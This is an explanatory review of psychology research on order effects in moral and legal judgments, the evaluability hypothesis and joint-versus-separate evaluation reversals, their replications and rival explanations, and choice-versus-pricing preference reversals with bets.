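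The same people then answered two problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, one about survivors and the other about deaths. On the first problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble if it was about deaths and 32% if it was about survivors, a gap of 47 points, compared with 40 points among other academics. Both groups' answers to the second problem moved towards their answers to the first. For example, people were more willing to gamble on the survivors problem if they had answered the deaths problem first.

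Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If that reading explained the framing effect, the effect should have been as strong when the problem came second as when it came first, because the wording was the same.

### Why does one case move more than the other?

If people only wanted their answers to match, judgments of Push should move towards those of Switch about as far as judgments of Switch move towards those of Push. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) proposes, based on a pattern in earlier studies, that order affects only judgments of actions people normally find acceptable, and only when an action they find unacceptable comes immediately before. This rule fits the large change in Switch, but the smaller changes in Push and Drop suggest that it is too strict.

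Wiegmann and Waldmann explain the asymmetry by how ambiguous each case is, an account that *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* (Leloup, Meert and Samson, 2018) summarizes and extends. In Push, the five can't be saved without killing the one, whereas in Switch the trolley might still stop after the bystander diverts it, so people can see that case in more than one way. A clear case can change how people see an ambiguous case that follows it, if they normally give opposite verdicts on the two. What comes before a clear case makes little difference, because people have already made up their minds about it.

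Leloup and colleagues tested this idea by varying the order of questions instead of cases. They gave 62 students short stories about everyday harms and asked how wrong the behaviour was for half of the stories and how much punishment it deserved for the other half. Some students answered the wrongness questions first, and others started with the punishment questions. People judge wrongness mainly by what someone intended, but they consider both intention and outcome when deciding on a punishment, which makes the punishment question more ambiguous.

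The results fit the account. Students who judged punishment first gave accidental harm an average punishment rating of 2.36 on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who had first spent half the session judging wrongness gave it 1.59, presumably because they were still concentrating on intentions. The wrongness ratings hardly changed with the order.

### Legal cases

An order effect can become law when courts follow precedent, because the first case decided affects how later courts decide similar ones. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, tested whether order affects such decisions in five studies with 1,023 people, nearly all without legal training. Three of the studies examined the effect of judging one case before another.

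In the first study, 199 adults from England and Wales played a judge. A hospital patient who wanted to end his life had asked the court to let him do so at the hospital, so that his organs could save two other people. He had multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other. Participants decided whether to grant the request and rated its acceptability from 0 to 100.

In the second, about 200 people played jurors in two cases based on a Victorian murder trial. In both, three sailors were starving in a lifeboat, and two of them killed and ate the third. In the Captain case, all three agreed to draw lots, and the captain lost and let the others kill him. In the Apprentice case, the captain and the mate secretly decided to kill the apprentice and did so while he slept. Participants gave a verdict and rated from 0 to 100 how reasonable it was for the survivors to argue that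 circumstances had forced them to kill.

| Case | Average rating, judged first | Average rating, judged second | Granted or acquitted, judged first | Granted or acquitted, judged second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 57.9 | 43.4 | 62% | 39% |
| Depression | 32.8 | 27.2 | 21% | 9% |
| Captain | 69.3 | 64.4 | 63% | 52% |
| Apprentice | 51.5 | 36.2 | 29% | 18% |

In each pair, one rating moved by about 15 points. The other moved by about 5, which was too little to rule out chance. The result for the multiple sclerosis case was similar to that for Switch. Most people granted the request when they saw it first, but most refused it after judging the less acceptable request from the patient with depression.

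Judgments of the Apprentice case moved in the opposite direction. People thought worse of the sailors who killed the apprentice after judging the sailors who drew lots, so their two answers became less alike. This contradicts the rule proposed in 2012, because the judgment that changed was of the less acceptable case, and it came after a more acceptable one. The third study, with 300 people, confirmed the result: 71% of those who judged only the Apprentice case convicted, compared with 92% of those who judged the Captain case first.

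Every case in the table got a lower rating when it came second. Some of the change may therefore come from participants generally becoming stricter after the first case, and an experiment with only two cases can't separate this from the effect of the particular case that came first. Participants in the trolley study showed no such tendency, and rated Push and Drop slightly more leniently when those cases came second.

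A natural explanation for the Apprentice result is that reading the Captain case makes people realize the sailors could have drawn lots. Troop and Lagnado tested this in the third study by giving some people only the Apprentice case, but with a prosecutor who pointed this out. 75% of them convicted, which is not reliably different from 71%. In a later study, the prosecutor told the story of the *Essex*, a whaling ship whose shipwrecked crew drew lots. Asked afterwards what the sailors could have done differently, 37% of those who read the story mentioned a fairer way of choosing, compared with 9% of those who did not. But the two groups rated the killing as almost equally reasonable, at 3.03 and 3.09 out of 7.

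These tests are evidence against the explanation but don't refute it, since most people who read about the *Essex* apparently didn't get the point. It is also possible that judging a fairer case gives people a standard for comparison that hearing about one doesn't.

### Bias or consistency?

Not everyone thinks order effects are a fault. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar cite them as evidence of consistency reasoning, in which people notice that they have judged two similar cases differently and revise the judgment that is harder to defend. Someone who condemns pushing and then reads Switch may see that both actions kill one person to save five, and conclude that diverting the trolley is also wrong. Campbell and Kumar believe this kind of reasoning has contributed to moral progress, such as the decline of racism.

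Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, object that none of the cited experiments tested for consistency reasoning, and that other explanations have evidence behind them. People may transfer the causal structure of the first case to the second, as Wiegmann and Waldmann propose, or they may treat the first case as new evidence and update their beliefs. Rehren and Blunden also think the effects are too small to explain how a society comes to reject slavery. In the 2012 study, judging Push first changed the rating of Switch by half a point, less than a tenth of the scale. The change was twice as large in 2015, but still far short of a moral conversion, and nobody has checked whether such changes last.

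The Apprentice result is a further problem for Campbell and Kumar. People who wanted to treat like cases alike should have become more lenient towards the sailors after excusing the ones who drew lots. Instead, they became harsher, perhaps because they saw an important difference between the cases. That may be reasonable, but it isn't the kind of reasoning Campbell and Kumar describe.

Consistency alone also can't explain why the order matters. Someone who believes that Switch and Push deserve the same verdict should believe it whichever they read first. The experiments may exaggerate the inconsistency, because people usually rate the first case before they see the second, so a later change of mind about the first isn't recorded. A fairer test would let people revise both answers after reading both cases. If the order effect disappeared, it would look more like learning than bias. If it remained,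 people would be reaching different conclusions from the same information, which would be hard to call reasonable.

### The order of facts within a scenario

Similar effects occur within a single scenario. In their other experiment, Leloup and colleagues gave 37 students 64 short stories that varied in what a person intended, what happened, and which of these came first. In one story, Steve puts a box of tins on a high shelf while Nathan works below. Steve thinks the shelf will hold, or thinks it will break, and it then either holds or breaks. The students gave Steve between 0 and 6 punishment tokens.

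The students gave more weight to whichever fact they read last, which psychologists call a recency effect. When Steve expected the shelf to break but it held, he got 3.31 tokens if the students read about his intention last and 3.02 if they read about the harmless outcome last. When the shelf broke by accident, he got 1.32 tokens if his innocent intention came last and 1.50 if Nathan's injury did, though this difference was only marginally significant. Order made little difference when intention and outcome were both good or both bad. The effect of order on these weights was slight, and intention mattered far more than outcome in either order.

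Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in 1992, offers an explanation. Suppose that a person's opinion of something is a number S between 0 (entirely unfavourable) and 1 (entirely favourable), and that each new fact has a value e between −1 and +1. The person revises their opinion after each fact, by these rules:

Favourable fact: new S = S + β(1 − S)e

Unfavourable fact: new S = S + αSe

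The constants α and β measure how sensitive the person is to unfavourable and favourable facts, and both are 1 at full sensitivity. A favourable fact raises the current opinion by a fraction of the distance between it and 1, while an unfavourable fact lowers the opinion by a fraction of its current value. The same unfavourable fact therefore lowers a high opinion more than a low one, and the same favourable fact raises a low opinion more than a high one.

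Take someone with full sensitivity who starts at 0.5 and learns one fact worth +0.5 and another worth −0.5:

- **Favourable fact first:** 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, then 0.75 − (0.75 × 0.5) = 0.375
- **Unfavourable fact first:** 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25, then 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.5) = 0.625

The same two facts leave the person with an unfavourable opinion in one order and a favourable one in the other. The second fact has the greater effect because the first has already raised or lowered the opinion, so it has further to fall or rise.

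The size of the gap follows from the rules. Let a be the strength of the favourable fact and b the strength of the unfavourable fact, ignoring the minus sign. At full sensitivity, a person who hears the favourable fact first ends at (S + (1 − S)a)(1 − b), and a person who hears it last ends at S(1 − b) + (1 − S(1 − b))a. The difference is ab, which is 0.25 in the example. At other sensitivities, the gap is αβab. It doesn't depend on the starting opinion S. Because the gap is a product, one weak fact keeps it small, and halving both sensitivities cuts it to a quarter.

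The order makes no difference when both facts are favourable, because each closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 1. It also makes no difference when both are unfavourable. This matches the finding that order mattered mainly when Steve's intention was favourable and the outcome unfavourable, or the reverse.

However, the students' result doesn't fit Hogarth and Einhorn's model perfectly. The model predicts that later facts will have more influence when people revise their opinion after each fact, but that the first fact will have more influence when they give a single answer after a short series of simple facts. The students answered only once, but they saw the facts one at a time, several seconds apart, so they may have been revising their opinions as they read. Research on the order of evidence in trials has also had mixed results. According to Troop and Lagnado, most studies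 find that the latest evidence has more influence, but some find the opposite, and one pair of researchers found evidence more persuasive when it followed the order of the story.

### What counterbalancing can and cannot fix

The usual remedy for these effects is counterbalancing, which means showing each order or position equally often so that its effects can average out. It works best for the position of options that people see together. Suppose 65% of people choose option A over B when A is on the left, and 55% do when it is on the right. If A appears on each side half the time, 60% choose it overall. Both options benefit equally from being on the left, so the bias may make a preference look weaker than it is, but it can't reverse the preference.

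The order of whole scenarios is different because the scenarios don't influence each other equally. In another invented example, 80% of people approve of a policy when they judge it alone, and 60% approve after judging another policy. A researcher who shows each order to half of the participants will report 70% approval, which matches neither rate.

Something similar happened with the multiple sclerosis case. A clear majority granted the request when they saw the case first, and a clear majority refused it when they saw it second. Pooling the two orders hides this, because 100 of 199 people granted the request overall, which makes the public look evenly divided. For this reason, Troop and Lagnado warn that reversing the order of two cases won't always deal with order effects.

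Counterbalancing can change which scenario gets more approval. Suppose that 72% of people approve of the second policy in the invented example, whether they judge it first or last. The first policy then has higher approval than the second among people who judge only one policy (80% to 72%), but lower approval in the counterbalanced results (70% to 72%).

Longer surveys make the problem worse. If each person judges ten policies in random order, only a tenth of the judgments of any policy come from people who haven't yet seen the others. If a policy gets 80% approval when it comes first and 60% in every later position, its average approval will be about 62%, however many people take part.

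To measure how people judge a scenario in isolation, a researcher can keep only each person's first answer, but in a survey of ten scenarios this discards nine-tenths of the data. A judgment made after seeing another scenario can also be the better one. If the second policy draws attention to a real flaw in the first, the 60% figure may reflect better-informed judgments than the 80% figure. The same can happen in joint evaluation. The researcher has to decide which judgment to measure before choosing the order of the questions.

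## Why do people favour one option side by side and the other when each is seen alone?

In Bazerman, Loewenstein and White's study of a dispute between neighbours, most people who saw both settlements preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each, but people who saw settlements one at a time rated the equal split higher. Hsee and colleagues explain this with the evaluability hypothesis. They think people can't easily tell whether $600 is a good settlement until they see another one, but don't need a comparison to dislike getting less than the neighbour. Someone who sees a single settlement therefore judges it mainly by whether it is equal, while someone who sees both notices the extra $100.

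### What people know about an attribute

Suppose two applicants to a business school are alike except that one scored 610 on the GMAT, an admissions test, and the other scored 590. Anyone who sees both and knows that higher scores are better will favour the one with 610. If each person sees only one applicant, the result depends on what they know about the test.

People who know only that higher is better can't tell whether 610 is a good score. On average they will rate 610 and 590 alike, as neither good nor bad, and a graph of their ratings against the scores would be flat.

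If people also know the average score, scores above it seem good and scores below it seem bad, but people can't tell how good or how bad. When the average is 500, both applicants look good and get similar ratings. When it is 600, one looks good and the other looks bad.

People who know the best and worst possible scores can place any score between them, so every increase in score raises the rating. The effect is larger when the range is narrow, so the 20 points between the applicants matter more if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800.

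Real ratings should be less tidy than this, because people guess at what they haven't been told. Someone who has never heard of the GMAT may still assume that a score of zero is bad.

To test these predictions, Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to imagine working in a university admissions office and to rate a foreign applicant, Jane, on her potential to succeed, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Jane had taken an exam invented for the study, and each student saw one of four scores. Some students knew nothing about how other people scored, some knew that the average was 1,250, and some knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400. The table gives their average ratings.

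| What students knew | Jane scored 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The best and worst scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Among students who knew neither the range nor the average of the scores, a 300-point difference raised Jane's rating by only 0.7, which could easily be chance. The same difference raised it by 5.3 among students who knew the range. Among those who knew only the average, most of the rise came between 1,200 and 1,300, where Jane's score went from below average to above it.

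Evaluability therefore depends on what the person judging knows about the attribute. A GMAT score means much more to an admissions officer than to most other people. Understanding the units is not always enough. A traveller who knows exactly what $50 is worth may still have no idea whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country. Attributes with only two possible values, such as whether a vase is broken, tend to be easy to evaluate because anyone who sees one value can imagine the other.

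### From evaluability to reversals

A reversal requires two options that are each better in some respect. Suppose J is better on an attribute that is hard to evaluate, and S is better on one that is easy. People who see only one option struggle to judge it on the hard attribute, so J and S get similar credit for it, and S gets the higher rating because of the easy attribute. People who see both options can easily tell which is better on each attribute. The hard attribute then counts for more, while the easy one gains less from the comparison because people already understood it. If the hard attribute is important enough, or the options differ enough on it, J gets the higher rating.

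The hypothesis predicts the direction of a reversal, but not that one will always occur. If people care little about the hard attribute, they will prefer S in joint evaluation too.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, reports four experiments on this idea. In one, 116 students imagined studying music and wanting a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries but a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but those who saw only one offered more if it was the undamaged one. A torn cover is plainly a defect, but few students know how many entries a music dictionary should have.

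A comparison shows which number is larger but not how much the difference matters. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), a blog post about an argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, suggests that the dictionary with 20,000 entries might be worse most of the time because it is heavier and slower to search. The students who paid more for it may have been better informed or may have been impressed by a big number.

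In the programmer study, Hsee checked whether the attributes were as easy or hard to evaluate as he had assumed. He asked the students who saw only one candidate how clear an idea they had of what that candidate's grades and programming experience meant, on a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). Their ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience.

Other researchers have found similar reversals. In one study that Hsee and colleagues describe, people voted for a congressional candidate who would create 5,000 jobs but had a conviction for a minor offence over one who would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. When people rated the candidates separately, the one with the clean record did better. In another, people slightly preferred a salary that was higher overall but fell over four years to a lower salary that rose, but the rising salary did better when people saw only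 one of the two. Most people can't easily tell whether 1,000 jobs is a lot without a comparison, but they can judge a conviction or a pay cut on its own.

These explanations are easy to invent after the fact, so the best evidence comes from an experiment in which Hsee changed how easy an attribute was to evaluate but kept the products the same. He asked 202 students what they would pay for a CD changer, which holds several discs. One model held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, while the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. Hsee told all the students that lower distortion meant better sound, and he told half of them that distortion ranged from 0.002% in the best machines to 0.012% in the worst.

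The table gives the average offers. J is the machine with the better sound, and S is the one that holds more discs.

| Experiment | J, seen together | S, seen together | J, seen alone | S, seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD changers, range unknown | $228 | $204 | $212 | $256 |
| CD changers, range known | $222 | $186 | $222 | $177 |

Among students who saw only one machine, those who weren't given the range paid $44 more for the one that held more discs, while those who were given it paid $45 more for the one with better sound. Students who saw both machines also paid more for the one with better sound, though by a slightly smaller margin. The range had no obvious effect on how much people care about sound quality in general, so it probably worked by helping students understand the distortion figure. When Hsee asked how clear an idea they had of that figure, the average answer rose from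 1.98 without the range to 2.53 with it. Their answers about disc capacity hardly changed.

All four of his experiments show convincingly that evaluation mode changes how much people value one option relative to the other, but they are less convincing evidence that the preference reverses. For a reversal, people must value J more when they see both options and S more when they see only one. In each experiment, one of these two differences was not statistically significant. It was the difference in separate judgments for the dictionaries and a pair of televisions, and the difference in joint judgments for the programmers and the CD changers.

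### When less is worth more

In the experiments described so far, each option is better in one way, so a person could reasonably prefer either. But in *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) found that people who see one option at a time will sometimes pay more for a product that is worse in every respect that should matter.

In one experiment, 69 students imagined buying ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, which made the serving look skimpy, and another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, which overflowed. Some students saw a drawing of only one serving and others saw both, with the amounts written out.

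In another experiment, 104 students priced dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all in good condition. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. Even without the broken pieces, the larger set had seven more pieces than the smaller one.

| Product | Larger option, seen alone | Smaller option, seen alone | Larger option, seen together | Smaller option, seen together |
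|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream (8 oz or 7 oz) | $1.66 | $2.26 | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Dinnerware (31 or 24 intact pieces) | $23.25 | $32.69 | $32.03 | $29.70 |

Hsee explains this by separating the amount people should care about from the reference they compare it with. Few people know what 7 or 8 ounces of ice cream should cost, but they can easily see whether the ice cream fills the cup, so the cup becomes the reference and its size affects what they would pay. With the dinnerware, the reference is the total number of pieces, and 31 intact pieces out of 40 looks bad. When people see both options, each becomes the natural reference for the other, and the cup or the broken saucers matter less.

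The effect occurs even when neither option looks bad. Hsee repeated the ice-cream experiment with life-sized drawings and no written amounts. The larger serving now exactly filled its cup, while the smaller one still rose above the rim of a much shorter cup. Students who saw only one serving offered $1.80 if it was the larger and $2.23 if it was the smaller. Those who saw both offered $2.02 for the larger and $1.81 for the smaller.

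Each student in the separate condition judged only one product, so none of them knowingly chose the worse one. Only the experimenter could see that the group had paid more for the worse product.

Hsee expects the effect to disappear among people who can judge the amount directly. Someone who sells ice cream for a living, for example, knows what 8 ounces is worth without considering the cup. The effect should also be less likely when both servings overflow, because the cups then give the same impression.

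He found a similar effect with gifts. He asked 83 students to imagine that a friend had given them either a $55 coat, from a shop where coats cost between $50 and $500, or a $45 scarf, from a shop where scarves cost between $5 and $50. The students rated the friend's generosity on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average was 5.63 for the scarf and 5.00 for the coat.

Hsee's claim that generosity should depend only on what the gift cost is debatable. A friend who buys nearly the best scarf in the shop seems to have tried to please, while one who buys nearly the cheapest coat seems to have tried to save money. The students may have drawn a sensible conclusion about the friend's attitude. The ice cream study is better evidence of a mistake, because the buyer of an overflowing cup gets nothing but the ice cream in it.

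### Do the results replicate?

The original experiments were small. The 69 students in the ice-cream study were divided among three versions, so each average is based on about two dozen people. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, preregistered their plans and repeated the gift, ice-cream and dinnerware experiments with 403 people.

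The less-is-better effect appeared in all three scenarios. It was largest for gifts, the case that is hardest to call an error, where Cohen's d was 0.99, compared with 0.70 in the original. The effect fell from 0.97 to 0.76 for dinnerware and from 0.74 to 0.32 for ice cream, though the ice cream effect was still too large to be chance.

The joint judgments replicated less well. People who saw both servings of ice cream still offered more for the larger one, but the standardized difference fell from 0.92 to 0.33. For the dinnerware it fell from 0.37 to 0.09, which is not reliably different from zero. People who saw both dinnerware sets could see that the larger one had everything in the smaller one plus seven more usable pieces, but they offered hardly any more for it.

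*Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, a talk on the replication at the 2025 meeting of SIPS, a society for improving psychological science, concluded that the proposed mechanism may not be supported. If a comparison makes the number of usable pieces easy to evaluate, people who see both sets should pay more for the larger one. That difference nearly vanished in the replication, although the more surprising result, that people who see only one set pay more for the smaller one, held up.

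A less damaging interpretation is that some people may have understood the comparison perfectly and not wanted the larger set's six extra cups and one extra saucer, which came with nine broken pieces to deal with. If so, the mistake was to assume that everyone would value the extra pieces. The smaller set still lost its clear advantage when people could see both, as the evaluability hypothesis predicts, but the replication gives no good evidence that people's preference between the two sets reverses. The ice-cream result is better evidence of a reversal, since both halves of it replicated, although both were weaker.

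### Can range information prevent reversals?

The CD-changer experiment suggests that researchers could make separate judgments agree with joint ones by telling people the range of any unfamiliar attribute. But this was one experiment, with 202 students split across six versions of the questionnaire, and there are several other reasons for caution.

The range helped partly because the two machines fell near opposite ends of it. A distortion of 0.003% was close to the best available and 0.01% was close to the worst, so one machine seemed excellent and the other poor. If the range had run from 0.001% to 1%, both machines would have looked excellent, and students who saw only one might have gone back to judging it by the number of discs. Whoever chooses which range to report can therefore influence people's judgments. According to Hsee and colleagues, earlier research found that changing the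 range affects judgments only of unfamiliar things, which are the things people need a range to judge.

Explaining only one attribute can create a reversal. Hsee asked 98 students to price one or both of two televisions. One scored 90 for clarity and 9 for warranty, and the other scored 40 and 18. At first the students knew only that higher scores were better. Those who saw both televisions offered more for the clearer one, and offers from those who saw only one leaned slightly the same way. Hsee then told the students that the warranty score was the warranty's length in months. Students who saw only one television now understood its warranty score but not its clarity score, and the television with the longer warranty got higher offers. Students who saw both still offered more for the clearer one.

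Knowing the range of values can make separate judgments comparable only if the same range applies to every option. In the study of gifts, students knew the full range of prices in each shop, but the ranges for the coat and the scarf were different, which contributed to the effect. If the friend had bought both from one shop where everything cost between $5 and $500, students would have had much less reason to think the scarf more generous.

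A researcher would therefore need to explain every attribute that people find hard to evaluate and use the same range for every option. The range also shouldn't be chosen for the researcher's convenience. This is feasible for CD changers, whose range can be taken from the market, but harder when nobody knows the best or worst possible value.

### Do reversals come from what people can justify?

The evaluability hypothesis has several rivals, and the neighbours' dispute is consistent with most of them. In 1998, Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni proposed that people are torn between what they want to do and what they think they should do. In the dispute, people want to reject a deal that favours the neighbour, but think they should consider the money. Separate evaluation leaves them freer to follow their feelings, because they aren't confronted with the $100 they are giving up.

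The best evidence for this account comes from a study of job offers. MBA students considered a higher salary at a company that paid similar people even more, and a lower salary at a company that paid similar people the same. They preferred the higher salary when they saw the offers side by side, but the equal salary when they rated the offers one at a time. Such students have a fair idea of what graduates earn, so the salaries should have been reasonably easy to evaluate even alone. Hsee and colleagues reply that a second offer makes even a familiar salary easier to evaluate. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a second option nearly always adds some information.

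Hsee and colleagues' objections to the rival account are stronger. It is often unclear in advance which attribute people want to consider and which they think they should. An employer might want to consider grades and feel obliged to consider experience, or the other way round. The account also doesn't explain the CD changer results, since learning the range of distortion doesn't obviously turn sound quality into something people want. They accept that the account may be right about disputes between money and fairness, where both processes could be at work.

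Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond preference reversal*, replace wants and duties with justifiability, which is whether people believe they should base a decision on an attribute. When two options differ on two attributes, a reversal could occur because one attribute matters more in joint evaluation, because the other matters more in separate evaluation, or for both reasons. Li and Hsee therefore change the method and use options that differ on only one attribute.

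Seeing options side by side should increase the effect of attributes that people think ought to count but find hard to evaluate, such as whether a programmer has written 100 or 200 programs. Attributes that are easy to evaluate but that people think ought not to count, such as whether an applicant belongs to a minority group that faces discrimination, should have a greater effect when each option is seen alone. An employer who sees only one applicant can be influenced by group membership without noticing, but an employer choosing between two otherwise identical applicants would have to admit, at least privately, that it decided the matter.

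Four experiments supported both predictions. One varied evaluability and justifiability independently, and another took place in a natural setting. The original hypothesis focused on attributes that are hard to judge, which gain influence when people compare options, so the important new result is that easy-to-judge attributes can lose influence. Lu and Hsee (2018), in *Joint evaluation versus single evaluation*, describe a reversal that could involve both effects. Employers favour a plain but experienced candidate over a good-looking, less experienced one when they see the two together, but rate the good-looking one higher when they see each alone. Years of experience may be hard to judge without a comparison, and good looks are easy to notice but hard to defend as a reason for hiring someone.

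Justifiability explains the ice cream result well, because few people would defend paying extra for a small cup. It doesn't clearly explain the neighbours' dispute. Many people would say fairness is a good reason to reject a settlement, and Hsee himself calls it a legitimate consideration in accepting a job. A researcher would have to ask participants which attributes they consider justified before using the account to predict a result.

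### Explanations based on how people combine attributes

Hsee describes another explanation that doesn't require one attribute to be harder to evaluate than the other. People who see two options may compare them one attribute at a time and put a value on each difference. People who see one option can't do this, so they value each of its attributes and add up the results. The two methods give different answers if, as in prospect theory, each extra dollar matters less than the one before.

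For example, let the value of a sum of money be its square root, and let the displeasure of getting less than the neighbour be 0.4 times the square root of the shortfall. Someone who sees one settlement at a time values them like this:

- **$600, with $800 for the neighbour:** √600 − 0.4 × √200 ≈ 24.5 − 5.7 = 18.8
- **$500 each:** √500 ≈ 22.4

The equal split is better. Someone who sees both compares the extra $100 with the $200 shortfall:

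- **Advantage of the $600 settlement:** √100 − 0.4 × √200 ≈ 10 − 5.7 = 4.3

The unequal settlement is now better, even though the curve and the dislike of falling behind are the same. An extra $100 is worth 10 when people value it as a separate amount, but only 2.1 when it raises a settlement from $500 to $600. The shortfall counts the same either way because the equal split has none.

These figures are invented, and the reversal depends on them. If the dislike of falling behind were multiplied by 0.1 or by 1, the same settlement would win in both modes. But the example shows that the neighbours' preferences could reverse even if they knew exactly what $600 meant to them. This explanation doesn't easily account for the CD changers, because telling people the range doesn't alter either machine's distortion or capacity.

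Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, propose that people average the parts of an option when they see it alone and add them up when they compare it with another. They tested this in four studies. A job at the investment bank Goldman Sachs looks impressive on a CV, and one at a small credit union looks mildly good. Adding the credit union to the CV lowers the average quality of the applicant's experience but raises the total, so it should hurt an applicant the employer sees alone and help one the employer compares with others.

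This explanation fits the dinnerware result closely. If an intact piece counts as 1 and a broken one as 0, the smaller set has the higher average (1 against 0.78) but the lower total (24 against 31). Hsee similarly predicts that a box of 24 fine chocolates will impress people more than the same chocolates with 16 cheap sweets added. He attributes this to evaluability, so the two accounts predict the same result but explain it differently.

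Averaging doesn't explain the ice cream result, because the larger serving contained no inferior ice cream to lower the average. It also doesn't explain why a printed range would change people's opinion of a CD changer. Of these accounts, only evaluability directly predicts that effect. It remains the best general explanation, but some of the reversals its supporters attribute to it probably have other causes as well.

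### Beyond pairs of options

The evaluability hypothesis began as an explanation of reversals. In *General Evaluability Theory* (2010), Hsee and Zhang broadened it into a theory of when people respond to differences in something they care about, such as income or room temperature. According to Lu and Hsee, evaluability in this theory depends on three things: whether people see options jointly or separately, how much they know about the attribute, and whether their sense of good and bad values is inborn or learned. People can tell that a room is freezing without comparing it to another, but they have to learn what counts as low distortion, and until they do, they depend on a comparison.

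The theory also covers cases in which a preference disappears without reversing. For example, people usually prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, but Amos Tversky and Craig Fox found this preference only when people compared the two gambles, not when different people judged each one. Hsee and colleagues suggest that the vagueness of the odds is easier to evaluate beside a gamble with clear odds. They also mention experiments in which students rated an entertaining lecturer with little to say above a dull one who covered the subject thoroughly. One reviewer of those experiments predicted that students who compared the lectures would pay more attention to their content.

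Hsee and Zhang claim that the theory also explains duration neglect (the tendency to judge an experience with little regard to how long it lasted) and errors in predicting feelings. Such a broad theory is useful if it makes predictions that could prove wrong in each case, but less impressive if researchers decide that an attribute was hard to evaluate only after finding that people ignored it. The programmer and CD-changer studies avoided this problem by asking participants how well they understood each attribute.

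Joint evaluation can change how attractive each option seems even when it doesn't reverse people's preferences. Hsee and colleagues cite work by Hsee and Leclerc in which poor products became more attractive when people saw them beside another product, while good products became less attractive. The better product stayed ahead, but prices or ratings would still differ between joint and separate evaluation. Hsee and colleagues say that differences in evaluability don't cause this effect.

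Nearly all experiments on joint evaluation show people two options, but real choices often involve more. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports three studies that added a third option to sets known to produce reversals. In the first two, this changed the reversal, as we would expect if people use the other options to work out what counts as a good value. In the programmer study, 70 programs looked impressive beside 10. If a third candidate had written 400, the same 70 might have looked mediocre, and the candidate with better grades might have got the highest offer.

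Even in joint evaluation, therefore, the ranking of two options can depend on which other options are shown. It probably also matters whether people answer with a choice or a price. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay* proposes that people who name a price think of what similar things cost elsewhere, and that this weakens the influence of the other options. If so, adding an option should change the prices people name less than it changes their choices. Most of the experiments in this section asked for prices, so they may understate how much the other options affect people's choices.

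## Do people's choices agree with the prices and ratings they give?

The programmer and CD-changer studies kept the form of the answer constant and varied whether people saw the options together. Older research set out to vary the form of the answer by comparing the option people choose with the one they price higher.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic demonstration in 1971, using pairs of bets. In each pair, the P-bet (for "probability") offers a good chance of a small prize, and the $-bet offers a small chance of a large one. In a version from *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024), the P-bet has a 94% chance of paying $4.75 and the $-bet has a 19% chance of paying $23.50. Both pay about $4.47 on average, so someone who dislikes risk should prefer the P-bet.

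Most people choose the P-bet over the $-bet. But when they state the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they typically ask more for the $-bet.

People who answer this way could lose money. Suppose someone prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, but would buy or sell the P-bet for $4 and the $-bet for $6. A trader could sell them the $-bet for $6, let them swap it for the P-bet, and then buy the P-bet for $4. They would end up with neither bet and $2 less than they started with.

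People rarely make the opposite reversal, choosing the $-bet but putting a higher price on the P-bet. If reversals were just careless mistakes, we might expect both kinds to be about equally common, so researchers looked for something that pushes people in one direction.

### Do incentives remove the reversal?

Economists objected that people answering hypothetical questions have little reason to think hard. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the reversal by paying people according to their answers and ruling out several other economic explanations. The reversal persisted, and even seemed stronger when people played for real money.

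Later critics have questioned that last result because of how researchers usually measure reversals. The usual measure is the share of people choosing the P-bet who priced the $-bet higher. Suppose 25 of every 100 people make this reversal with or without incentives, but incentives reduce the number who choose the P-bet from 50 to 36. The measure then rises from 50% to 69%, although reversals are no more common. The evidence that incentives fail to remove the reversal is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make it worse.

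### Scale compatibility and prominence

The standard explanation is scale compatibility, the principle that people give more weight to an attribute when it is in the same units as their answer. A price is an amount of money, so people naming one give more weight to the prize and less to the chance of winning it.

A small change in weight is enough to reverse the ranking. Let the score of a bet be its chance of winning multiplied by prize^w, where w is the weight of the prize. The two bets tie when w is 1. Suppose that w is 0.9 when people choose and 1.1 when they name a price:

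- **Choosing:** the P-bet scores 0.94 × 4.75^0.9 ≈ 3.8, and the $-bet scores 0.19 × 23.50^0.9 ≈ 3.3
- **Pricing:** the P-bet scores 0.94 × 4.75^1.1 ≈ 5.2, and the $-bet scores 0.19 × 23.50^1.1 ≈ 6.1

These weights are invented, but they show that people need not ignore the odds for the $-bet to get the higher price.

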